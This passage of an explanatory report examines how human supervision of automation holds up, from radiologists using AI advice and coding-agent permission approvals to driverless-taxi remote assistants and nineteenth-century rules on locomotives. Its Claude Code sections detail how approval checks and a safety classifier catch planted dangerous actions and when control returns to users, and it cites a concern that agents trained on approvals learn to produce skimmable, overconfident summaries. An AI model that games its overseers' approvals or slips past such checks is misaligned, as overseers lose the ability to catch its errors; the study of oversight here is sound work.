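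Newer software may change these results less than expected. MASAI and the Spanish trial both used version 1.7 of Transpara, which *Performance across different versions* compared with version 2.1 on Norwegian data. The newer version gave the top risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had already found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the share barely changed, at 44.5% against 45.0%.

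Google's mammography system needed a different kind of human check when it was tried in Britain. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) found the system more sensitive than the first human reader on 115,973 old mammograms. But live data from 12 sites differed enough from the old data that the researchers had to reset the threshold at which the system flagged a mammogram. A radiologist who sees one case at a time could hardly detect such a shift. Someone has to compare results across thousands of patients, and a hospital might need that person long after it stops needing a second reader.

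### Doctors who get advice from an AI

Mammography software points to a spot that a radiologist can inspect. Results have been less encouraging when doctors had to weigh an AI's opinion against their own. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues gave professional radiologists chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, although background information about the patient did.

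Agarwal and colleagues traced this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own reading. To illustrate the second mistake, suppose a disease has odds of 1 to 9, and a shadow on the image multiplies those odds by six. The odds become 6 to 9, a probability of 40%. If the AI then reports the disease because of the same shadow, the radiologist has learned nothing new. A radiologist who treated the report as separate evidence would multiply the odds by six again and get 80%.

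Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can unlearn these habits, a hospital should send each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI advice. They kept this result in a revision dated August 2026.

A trial with a chatbot had a similar outcome. Sánchez reports that 50 physicians worked through written cases, and half of the physicians had access to GPT-4, a language model from 2023. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Because the trial was small, it could have missed a benefit of up to eight percentage points.

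Doctors who underweight advice can still be misled by bad advice. In an experiment that Sánchez summarises, 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. This is consistent with the findings of Agarwal and colleagues, since a doctor who gives every suggestion the same modest weight will use the good ones too little and the bad ones too much. A supervisor needs to be able to tell good suggestions from bad ones. The experimenters made 12 of 40 suggestions wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown.

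A missing AI prompt can mislead a reader as much as a false one. Ten British screening readers looked at 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The 60 examinations included an unusually high number of AI errors.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes catching an AI's errors from the more demanding goal of synergy, in which a person and an AI together do better than either alone. Synergy is uncommon. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments and found that human-AI teams did better on average than people working without AI, but worse than the better of the two partners working alone, by about 0.23 standard deviations. Teams tended to outperform the better partner when that was the person and to do worse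 when it was the AI. The losses were concentrated in decisions rather than creative work.

All of these experiments tested models that are now old, and those that Vaccaro's team combined date from before mid-2023. Better models raise the standard that a human partner has to beat, but they don't obviously change how people weigh advice. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a newer experiment, again found that people gave AI recommendations too little weight. Training doesn't fully solve the problem either. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI and still reasoned less accurately when a language model's suggestions contained planted errors. Because the trial had no untrained group, it couldn't show whether the course had helped.

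### Five years of records from one hospital system

Experiments of this kind last hours, and doctors may change their habits over years. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists through 117,063 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Their hospital system introduced the AI site by site from August 2019. Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged in the first year and 12% in the second, after which the rate levelled off. When the AI found no clot, they disagreed 2–3% of the time throughout.

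The fall in the rejection rate could mean that radiologists had learned when to trust the system or that they had stopped looking as hard. Telling which requires knowing how many flags were false. If 20% were false, radiologists at first rejected too many flags and later too few.

The software recorded how often radiologists moved the pointer over an alert to see more. Those who did so for about a quarter of alerts accepted 91% of the flagged clots. Those who did so for 8% of alerts accepted 81%, as did those who did so for 45%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the 8% group was bypassing the system and the 45% group was vetting it. Two supervisors with the same rejection rate may therefore be doing quite different amounts of checking.

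The monthly number of these scans per radiologist nearly doubled over the period, from 5.3 to 10.4, while patients' death rates stayed about the same. The stable death rates are reassuring, but they are a rough measure of missed clots, and other care may have improved in the same years.

### Supervisors who lose the skill

Bainbridge worried that the first generation of automated plants relied on skills that their operators had learned by hand and their successors would never acquire. Sánchez reports an early measurement from colonoscopy, at four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Before the change, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. In the three months after it, that rate fell to 22.4%.

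The patients or the season may have differed between the two periods, since nobody assigned the doctors at random. If the loss is real, the harm it does depends on how often the AI is switched off. In a randomised trial elsewhere, AI raised detection from 40.4% to 54.8%, a gain of 14 percentage points compared with a possible loss of six. A clinic that always has the AI running would therefore have a net gain in detection, but the doctors it relies on to supervise the AI would be less able to notice when it misses something.

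### Approving a coding agent's actions

Coding agents, AI systems that write and run software for a user, have generated much larger records of supervision. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, used to ask permission before each action by default, which put the user in the loop. Users could also have all actions approved automatically and step in when they saw something wrong, which put them on the loop.

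Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) tracked how people moved between these positions. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions they did so in over 40%. Interruptions also increased, from about 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. A turn is the agent's work from when it starts until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

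Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise rather than a loss of supervision. That is plausible, but the rise in interruptions is weaker evidence than it looks. A new user can refuse permission for an action, while a user on automatic approval has to interrupt it, so interruptions may have replaced refusals. Many interruptions also had nothing to do with errors. About 32% supplied missing context or a correction, while 17% came from users who found the agent slow or excessive. If the 32% share applies to all users, corrections rose from about 1.6% of turns to 2.9%. People who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to stay, so some of them may have trusted it from the start.

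The same study found signs that supervision lagged behind what the agent could do. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. They grew steadily instead of jumping whenever a better model came out, which suggests that users' habits partly limited the agent.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions and estimated that users made about 70% of the decisions about what the agent should do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Users who knew the subject well were better at rescuing work that had gone wrong. Among sessions that hit trouble, 15% of those with expert users ended in success backed by firm evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 4% of those with novices. Claude judged who had made each decision and how expert each user was, so errors in its judgement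 would affect all of these figures.

### Automatic approval becomes the default

In August 2026 Anthropic stopped asking most individual customers and small teams to approve each action in new Claude Code sessions (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Instead, a classifier, which is a second AI system, began reviewing the actions and blocking risky ones. In October the company extended the change to most of its Claude apps.

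Anthropic's first argument was that users approved 97% of permission requests. This figure alone doesn't show that they had stopped reading the requests, because if one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect supervisor approves 99.9%. Stronger evidence is that the same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. Many had also stopped supervising already, since a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skipped permission checks altogether.

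To measure the detection rate directly, the company then paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent and swapped one permission request in each session for a clearly dangerous one. The testers refused about 14% of the dangerous requests, and the classifier blocked 89%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, as expected from research on complacency.

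Testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous requests that the classifier let through, about 5%. A human check that catches one error in seven on its own would therefore catch only about one in twenty of the errors the classifier misses. Under the break-even rule, the classifier makes the human check less valuable in two ways, because fewer errors remain and people are worse at spotting them.

The testers had less reason to be careful than developers working on real projects, because the code was not theirs and they knew they were in a study, though not what it was measuring. A full comparison would also include how often the testers and the classifier each blocked safe actions, since a classifier that blocked everything would catch 100% of the dangerous ones.

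Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic approval. But users chose their own mode, and the comparison covers only flagged sessions. If, for example, the systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automatic ones, harm would be slightly more common overall with automatic approval.

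The reported gain in output has a similar weakness, because the busiest developers may have been the first to switch. Among business customers who had adopted the new mode, its users completed about 25% more pull requests (sets of proposed changes to a program). Anthropic holds the data behind all of these figures, and it has a commercial interest in customers letting its agent run for longer. Outside firms carried out some of its other safety tests, but nobody outside the company can check the usage logs.

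Even Anthropic did not recommend removing people everywhere. It still advised customers to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Redesign the human check or automate it?

Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh of the AI company Hugging Face and Samir Passi of the research institute Data & Society argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so users fall back on shortcuts such as trusting a fluent summary. As they do less of the work themselves, they lose the knowledge they would need to catch a mistake. The AI may get worse too. If developers train it on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, it will learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim.

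Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to design the human's task as carefully as the agent's. A reviewer might have to record a view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or judge a batch of related changes together instead of dozens of single steps. Employers could enforce breaks, rotate staff and have them regularly do the work without AI. They could also plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. Bainbridge had rejected a similar idea, arguing that operators would stop trusting a system that failed more often. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that managers could use the measurements to judge workers' performance.

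They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. They agree that better displays and explanations would help but doubt that these are enough, since tired people don't read explanations closely. Their doubt fits the user studies of computer-operating agents described earlier, in which a better display made reviewers faster and more confident but not more accurate. The most ambitious objection is that well-trained AI will eventually need no overseer, and they answer that nobody has yet shown this.

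The paper supports its account of the problem better than it supports its remedies. Much of its evidence concerns chatbots, essay writing and workers' own accounts of boredom. The remedies come mostly from other fields, and nobody has tested them together on people supervising agents. They would also slow each check, which gives a firm that pays by the hour another reason to drop the check.

If people get worse at approving actions the more of them they see, that is a reason to replace them with a classifier whose detection rate stays level through a long session. The classifier costs little to run and leaves people free to examine plans, where they still raise objections. But someone has to notice when the classifier fails, a problem Bainbridge raised about alarms. Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session.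 This returns control at the most difficult moment to someone who may not have approved an action for weeks.

The two proposals overlap more than their titles suggest, since Mitchell and colleagues also favour automatic checks for anything that needs no judgement. The proposals differ on whether people can become good enough at checking individual actions to justify the time it takes. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning developers to ordinary approvals, a redesigned review or a classifier, planting harmless errors in the developers' own projects, and counting how many errors each method caught per hour of human work.

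### Companies that brought people back

Some firms have withdrawn people and then changed their minds. In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that an AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer-service chats, which it equated to the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna kept the assistant but began recruiting again so that customers could always reach a person.

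Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its job cuts faster. In July 2025 it said it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot that, by its account, had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union took the dispute to the national workplace tribunal and said that calls were rising, with managers answering phones and staff working overtime. In August the bank apologised and told the 45 workers they could stay. The union's pressure and the unanswered calls both gave the bank reason to reverse the cuts, so it is unclear which changed its mind.

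The staff at both companies had mostly answered customers themselves rather than watched a machine do it. Their return is better evidence that the machines could not yet do the whole job than that supervisors had been catching errors. These cases also don't show how often withdrawal fails, because newspapers report the embarrassing failures, while firms that withdraw their staff without trouble have nothing to announce.

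## Driverless taxis and trucks in service

Companies that run driverless vehicles usually withdraw the person on board in stages, because a mistake could kill someone. Regulators issue permits for several of these stages, so the dates are easier to establish than in most industries.

### From safety driver to empty car

A safety driver sits behind the wheel of a self-driving car and takes over when it makes a mistake. Companies usually start testing on a closed course, move to public roads with a safety driver, and then send the car out empty. The first passengers tend to be employees, followed by paying customers. In the last stage, the vehicle no longer has a steering wheel.

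The ride-hailing company Uber, the car maker Lucid and the self-driving company Nuro are partway through these stages in the San Francisco Bay Area. In October 2025, people were still driving the test cars by hand (Bloomberg, *Uber to Take on Waymo in San Francisco With Lucid Robotaxis*, 2025). *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver* (Faisal, 2026) describes most of the later steps.

| Date | Stage | Who is in the car |
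|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Road tests by hand | A driver |
| December 2025 | Self-driving road tests | A safety driver |
| April 2026 | Rides for Uber employees | A safety driver and passengers |
| November 2026 | Driverless tests in four cities | Nobody |
| Next | Driverless rides for Uber employees | Passengers only |
| First quarter of 2027 (planned) | Public launch | Paying passengers only |

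In May 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles gave Nuro permission to test these cars without a driver. Electrek reports that the permit covers two counties and allows testing by day or night at up to 45 mph. According to EVMagz, the permit did not let Nuro carry passengers without a safety driver or charge for rides.

Nuro held the permit for about six months before using it on public roads, so the law was not what kept the safety driver in the car during that time. Before removing the driver, the company ran driverless tests on a closed course in Las Vegas, which included encounters with pedestrians and vehicles that failed to give way. The launch also slipped, as the partners still expected it in 2026 when asked for a date in January (Chowdhry, 2026, *Lucid, Nuro, And Uber Unveil Global Robotaxi, Begin Autonomous Road Testing*). The law matters again at the next stage, because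 carrying passengers without a safety driver requires further approval.

### Taxis without a steering wheel

Amazon's subsidiary Zoox designed its taxi with no steering wheel and four inward-facing seats. ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) reports that on 30 July 2026 the federal safety regulator NHTSA cleared the company to charge for rides once it has state and local approval. Zoox had been giving free rides in Las Vegas and San Francisco since 2025. The federal approval covers up to 2,500 vehicles, and Amazon hopes eventually to build as many as 10,000 a year.

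Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, objected that Zoox had not provided detailed evidence that its vehicles could operate safely. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, answered that regulators wrote most vehicle rules decades ago on the assumption that a person would drive. The agency has also proposed allowing driverless taxis without brake pedals.

Removing the steering wheel makes it harder to restore human supervision. If Nuro's cars perform badly, the company can put safety drivers back the next day. Zoox's vehicles have no steering wheel, so the company would have to take them off the road or rely on remote staff.

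### One remote assistant for 43 cars

Much of the remaining human help comes from remote assistants. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that on 17 February 2026 the company had about 70 of them on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. Waymo treats its staffing ratio as confidential, but these figures imply one assistant for every 43 vehicles. At an assumed wage of $40 an hour, the labour cost per vehicle-hour is

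$40 / 43 ≈ $0.93,

compared with $40 for a driver in each car.

This estimate counts every car in the fleet, including those parked or charging. If only half were in service, the cost per working car would be about $1.87 an hour. However, about half of the assistants work in the Philippines, where much lower wages would reduce the cost. Neither estimate includes the people who clean, charge and recover the cars.

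A second estimate comes from Waymo's weekly totals. With 70 assistants on duty at all times, they work a total of 11,760 hours a week, and the cars gave more than 400,000 rides. The average ride therefore used less than 1.8 minutes of an assistant's time, which costs at most $1.18 at the assumed wage.

China has required far more staff per vehicle. Trial guidelines that its transport ministry issued in December 2023 allow fully driverless taxis to use remote safety staff, but require at least one for every three vehicles. At the same $40 hourly wage, that would cost $13.33 per vehicle-hour, about fourteen times Waymo's figure. This is two-thirds less than the cost of a driver in each car, so companies would still have a reason to remove the driver even under a strict staffing rule.

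A ratio of one to 43 works only while few cars need help at once. In December 2025 a power cut put traffic lights out across much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars blocked streets until the company suspended service. Waymo said afterwards that a surge of requests for confirmation had delayed its responses. Drivers in the cars would not have had to wait for a response. If 700 cars requested help at the same moment and each answer took 30 seconds, 70 assistants would need five minutes to clear the queue, and a car might need help again at the next dark junction.

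### What the assistants may do

In February 2026 Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, asked seven companies how they used remote assistants. His office published the replies together, beginning with Interiano's *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (2026).

| Company | What remote staff may do | Where they work |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer requests and suggest a path | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines |
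| Tesla | Give advice, change the car's path and, as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph | Texas and California |
| Zoox | Monitor the fleet and suggest a path on request | United States |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another | Las Vegas |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest manoeuvres outside the car's pre-approved behaviour | Michigan |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | United States |
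| Aurora (trucks) | Give information and advice | Texas and Pennsylvania |

In normal operation, all seven companies leave steering and braking to the vehicle, which can reject unsafe advice. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but it had never used the tool outside training. Tesla's staff can take control only when a car is stopped or nearly stopped.

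Waymo's assistants wait in a pool until a car sends a request, then answer it within seconds. They do not watch the cars continuously. The car usually resolves the question before the answer arrives, so assistants are in the loop only for the small part of driving when a car waits for their answer. This avoids some of the boredom of watching a quiet display, but an assistant who joins halfway through a problem has only a few seconds to understand it.

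Remote assistants also cannot help with mistakes that a car doesn't recognise. If the car fails to detect a pedestrian, a safety driver can brake, but a remote assistant would receive no request for help. Replacing a safety driver with a remote assistant therefore reduces supervision more than moving the safety driver's job to a desk would.

### What Markey's inquiry found

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their assistants intervene, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Without this figure, outsiders cannot tell whether a company has few assistants because its cars rarely need help or because it has hired too few.

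With Waymo's staffing, the assistants could have given at most about 3.5 answers per ride if each answer took 30 seconds and they took no breaks. The true figure is presumably much lower. Cruise, a driverless-taxi company that has since closed, was more open. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said in November 2023 that its cars received remote help 2–4% of the time.

Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now. It did not disclose how often remote interactions occur. The company presents the change as progress, and it may be, but a falling share does not show that the total number of requests fell.

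The companies' practices also differed widely. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work under eight hours and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Waymo was the only company with assistants overseas, and those in the Philippines need a local driving licence but not an American one. Average connection delays ranged from about 100 to at least 300 milliseconds.

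Markey's office treats these delays as a serious danger and cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving unsafe. The research is less relevant to assistants who only give advice, because the car keeps steering and braking while it waits. Wrong advice is a better-documented problem. Waymo's cars can reject bad advice, but federal investigators found that one illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after an assistant gave it incorrect information.

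Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate and is preparing legislation on remote assistants, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

### The crash record

The best independent comparison is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers. It reports that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. The study covered about 50 million driverless miles in four cities between 2021 and 2024.

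The main difficulty was that companies report scrapes that most drivers would never mention to the police. In *Rise of the machines*, the study behind the IIHS figures, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read each incident's description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. Only 22% of the 736 incidents met that standard, including 64 that involved driverless Waymo cars.

These judgements are subjective, and 64 crashes are few once divided among cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where it had driven little. The study covers only Waymo because other companies do not publish enough mileage data.

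Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. They had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than its benchmark for human drivers, close to the 81% that IIHS found. They also had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, about three where human drivers would have had about 58. The benchmark leaves out freeways, and Waymo acknowledges that no perfect comparison exists.

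Deaths alone are still too rare for a comparison between Waymo and human drivers. Americans have roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so average drivers would have had only three or four over Waymo's distance. Death rates on city streets also differ from the national average.

None of these figures measures how much a safety driver contributed, since they compare driverless cars with human drivers. Teoh and colleagues counted 25 police-reportable crashes of Waymo cars with a safety driver, but Waymo publishes only its driverless mileage. A crash rate for the supervised cars would help show how much safety Waymo gave up when it removed the drivers.

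### How a company decides to remove the driver

A company has to remove its first driver before it can build a crash record like Waymo's. In March 2026 Nuro told Markey that it had driven 1.7 million autonomous miles with no at-fault incidents. The human benchmark in Waymo's comparison is 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, and at that rate an average driver would have about a 70% chance of driving 1.7 million miles without a serious crash. Nuro would need about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was below the benchmark.

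Companies must therefore decide when to remove safety drivers based partly on simulation, closed-course tests and records of when the drivers stepped in. Most of the mileage that could confirm that decision comes after the drivers are removed.

The cost argument against a safety driver is strong for a system with a long record. At $40 an hour and 20 mph, a safety driver costs $2 a mile. Waymo's cars have one injury crash about every 1.5 million miles, so even if safety drivers prevented every one, they would cost about $3 million per crash prevented. Nearly half of those crashes were front-to-rear collisions. Teoh and colleagues found that the driverless vehicle was seldom the one that struck the other, and a safety driver can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

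Competition may also lead companies to withdraw safety drivers sooner. Uber and its partners will compete directly with Waymo, whose fleet has no drivers to pay, and Zoox and Tesla are trying to catch up. A company that keeps safety drivers for another year pays for them while its rivals gain customers. But the delay to the Uber launch suggests that other concerns sometimes outweigh competition.

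### Tesla's monitors and Aurora's observer

Tesla told Markey that it had operated a "fully autonomous rideshare service" in Austin since June 2025. When the service opened, an employee sat in the front passenger seat of each car to monitor the ride and could stop the car. In January 2026 Tesla began offering some rides without a monitor. One therefore could not tell from the company's description when supervision ended. Similarly, some metro lines still carry an attendant on trains designed to run without one.

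Aurora began making truck deliveries between Dallas and Houston with nobody in the driver's seat in spring 2025. Within weeks it moved an observer into that seat at the request of the truck maker, Paccar. Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, said Paccar was concerned about prototype parts in the truck, and that the observer would not drive and was not needed for safety.

This reversal shows that a supplier can insist on a human presence that the operator considers unnecessary, perhaps because the supplier worries about its own liability or reputation. Neither a regulator nor a crash caused the reversal. The case also shows that labour savings do not always decide when the driver is withdrawn, even in long-distance trucking, where the reason to remove the driver is particularly strong because a driver must rest and a driverless truck can continue through the night.

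Aurora has retrained some of its former vehicle operators as remote assistants. But if trucking reached Waymo's ratio of one assistant to 43 vehicles, only a small fraction of truck drivers could move into these jobs.

### Two crashes that helped to end programmes

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but the software failed to identify her correctly or predict her path, and the safety driver had been looking at a phone.

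The National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2019 that the probable cause of the crash was the inattention of the driver, who was supposed to be supervising the car. It also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little to prevent automation complacency. Uber had earlier reduced the staff in each test car from two to one.

Uber suspended its tests, later resumed them on a smaller scale and sold the programme to Aurora in 2020. Maxwell (2026), in *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests In Bay Area*, links Uber's departure to both the crash and a trade-secrets lawsuit.

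Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, had no safety driver in the car during its worst crash. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi struck her, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, partly because officials said the company had misrepresented what happened. Cruise then halted driverless operations nationwide.

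Cruise resumed testing with safety drivers in 2024, but General Motors stopped funding the taxi service that December, citing the cost and growing competition. A human might have realised that someone was under the car, but much of the harm to Cruise came from losing regulators' trust.

These cases change the break-even calculation. Suppose an injury crash costs a company $200,000 and a $2-a-mile safety driver prevents 60% of such crashes. The driver costs more than they save once the car would have fewer than one injury crash every 60,000 miles without them. Human drivers in Waymo's comparison have one about every 265,000 miles, so the company would remove its safety drivers while the car would still have injury crashes over four times as often as a human driver.

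If one injury crash in 1,000 also destroyed a business worth $5 billion, the average cost of an injury crash would rise by $5 million, and the break-even rate would move to about one injury crash every 1.6 million miles. A company that fears losing its whole business may therefore keep safety drivers until its cars are much safer than human drivers, even if the law makes it pay for little of the damage.

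Other incidents have not led to the return of safety drivers. In Texas, a Waymo car tried to go the wrong way on a carpool lane in March 2026 and another drove into flood water in April, according to ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026). NHTSA has responded to unsafe behaviour by driverless vehicles with investigations and recalls. Unlike a safety driver, who protects only one car, a recall can change the software in every car.

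### Proposals to require a person on board

In autumn 2026 the Minneapolis City Council passed an ordinance requiring a human monitor in every driverless ride-hailing car. According to Rogelberg's *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles* (2026), the original proposal called for a licensed driver, paid at least the minimum wage, with immediate access to the steering, brakes and accelerator. Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed the ordinance. On 15 October seven council members voted to override the veto, two short of the nine needed, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026). Supporters said they would try again.

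Hughes (2026) argues in *Minneapolis Proposes Requiring A Human Behind The Wheel In Waymos* that employment was the stronger motive. Supporters wanted to protect thousands of ride-hailing jobs. Waymo called the proposal a "de facto ban", and Frey called what the council passed a back-door ban. At an assumed $16 an hour, a monitor in each car would cost about 17 times as much as Waymo's remote assistants, on top of the cost of an expensive automated car.

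The safety argument for keeping a human monitor in the car is weaker for serious crashes than for other failures. At Waymo's current rate, a monitor working full time at 20 mph would see one injury crash in about 37 years, and few people could stay alert for that long. But a monitor could move a car that was blocking a fire engine, keep it out of flood water or take over when the traffic lights failed. The companies reply that remote assistants and field staff can handle most such problems, though the San Francisco power cut showed that this help may be too slow when many cars need it at once.

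The employment argument for keeping a monitor applies even if the monitor prevents nothing. A city could require monitors just to preserve jobs, but passengers or the company would have to pay for them, and the company might stay away. Waymo had been testing in Minneapolis with people behind the wheel and had not yet opened to customers, so the city could lose the service without taking it away from existing riders.

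States have faced similar disputes. California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 requiring human operators in heavy self-driving trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. In February 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul withdrew a proposal to expand driverless services beyond New York City, where unions had pushed to limit them.

St. Paul, next to Minneapolis, is moving more slowly. In October its council asked the city's planning commission to study safety, data-sharing and protections for workers. Better data would let a city require monitors only until a company had shown a good enough record, rather than indefinitely or not at all.

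## Laws and labour agreements that keep or release the supervisor

Minneapolis tried to require human monitors in driverless taxis, a requirement with precedents going back to the 1860s. Some rules on supervision delay the withdrawal of supervisors an operator would rather do without. Others allow withdrawal by setting conditions under which a machine may run with less human checking. Either kind can produce a nominal supervisor, who holds the post but checks very little.

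### Walking ahead of the engine

In 1865 Britain's Parliament required three people to accompany every locomotive on the roads. One had to walk at least sixty yards ahead with a red flag, to warn riders and help horses past. The speed limit fell from 10 mph to 4 mph in the country and from 5 mph to 2 mph in towns.

The law's sponsors wanted more engines on the roads, though it later became a byword for hostility to new machines. Most of the engines were steam traction engines for farm work. An 1861 law let the Home Secretary restrict them wherever local authorities complained. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the Earl of Hardwicke told the House of Lords that complaints had become so frequent that the engines had almost gone out of use. Lord Kinnaird, who owned two, said it was hard to get one into a field in the dark.

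According to Hansard, the Home Secretary, Sir George Grey, told the Commons that he had never banned the engines. In several districts he had confined them to the night, generally from ten or eleven o'clock until six or seven in the morning. The bill repealed his power to do this and relied instead on the walker, lower speeds and local control in towns. Farmers had to accept the walker as one of the conditions for working by day.

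The evidence was mostly stories about horses. One MP reported that engines had used the narrow streets of Rochester and Chatham for seven years without an accident. The Earl of Caithness had driven 160 miles from Inverness to John o'Groats without frightening any horses. Grey said that fatal accidents had occurred but did not say how many. No one in either debate compared engines that had a walker with engines that had none.

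Some MPs already worried about nominal supervision. Sir Baldwin Leighton warned that an attendant who did not have to go ahead would usually be chatting to the man on the engine. By 1877 people complained that the flag had often become "a coloured rag on a little stick", as one MP put it in Hansard. Colonel Chaplin, who wanted to reform the law, cited evidence given to an 1873 committee that the flag itself frightened horses. Even witnesses who opposed the engines had admitted that horses soon got used to them. Another MP replied that 12 of the committee's 15 witnesses had an interest in promoting the machines.

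In 1878 Parliament dropped the flag in England and shortened the distance to twenty yards, but still required the walker. Foreign competition did more than the evidence about horses to end the rule for cars. Introducing a bill in 1896, the minister Henry Chaplin said that England had fallen far behind other countries and that foreigners held the chief patents, as Hansard reports. He expected a large new trade and many jobs. Opponents worried about damage to roads, horse breeding and cabmen's livelihoods, but none defended the walker. The *Locomotives on Highways Act 1896* exempted vehicles from the rule if they weighed under three tons and normally gave off no smoke or visible vapour.

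Having to follow a man on foot barely slowed a traction engine hauling a heavy load at 4 mph, and Colonel Chaplin said in 1877 that the use of these engines had grown faster in the past five years than ever before. But a car that could do 12 mph lost two-thirds of its speed. Although the rule was in force for 31 years, it probably delayed British motoring by about a decade at most, because light cars were developed on the Continent only in the 1880s and early 1890s.

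### Firemen on diesel locomotives

On American railways, a labour agreement kept firemen on diesel locomotives. Steam locomotives needed a fireman to tend the fire, but the diesels that appeared in the late 1920s did not. The D.C. Circuit's ruling in *Brotherhood of Railroad Trainmen v. Akron & BBR Co* (1967) describes how the firemen's union began negotiating in 1933 to keep its members on the new locomotives. In 1937 nearly all the country's railways signed the National Diesel Agreement, which provided for a fireman on practically every diesel.

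By the late 1950s, when almost every locomotive was a diesel, the railways were losing business to other transport and wanted to drop the firemen. The union answered that firemen kept a lookout, relieved the driver of work and provided a pool of trained men who could become drivers. A presidential commission studied the dispute, and some of its members rode trains to observe the work. The commission issued a 186-page report in February 1962, according to Presidential Emergency Board No. 154's *PEB 154 Report*. The railways broadly accepted its recommendations, but the unions did not.

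In August 1963, with a national strike looming, Congress sent the dispute to binding arbitration, and the arbitrators ruled that November, according to the National Mediation Board's *1964 Annual Report* (1964). Time called it the first arbitration Congress had imposed in peacetime. The Harvard Crimson's *The Railroads* (1963) reports that the award eliminated 90% of the firemen's jobs but dismissed only 3,500 of the 40,000 men (Time put the total at 33,000). Most of the rest could stay until they died, retired, resigned or were offered a comparable job.

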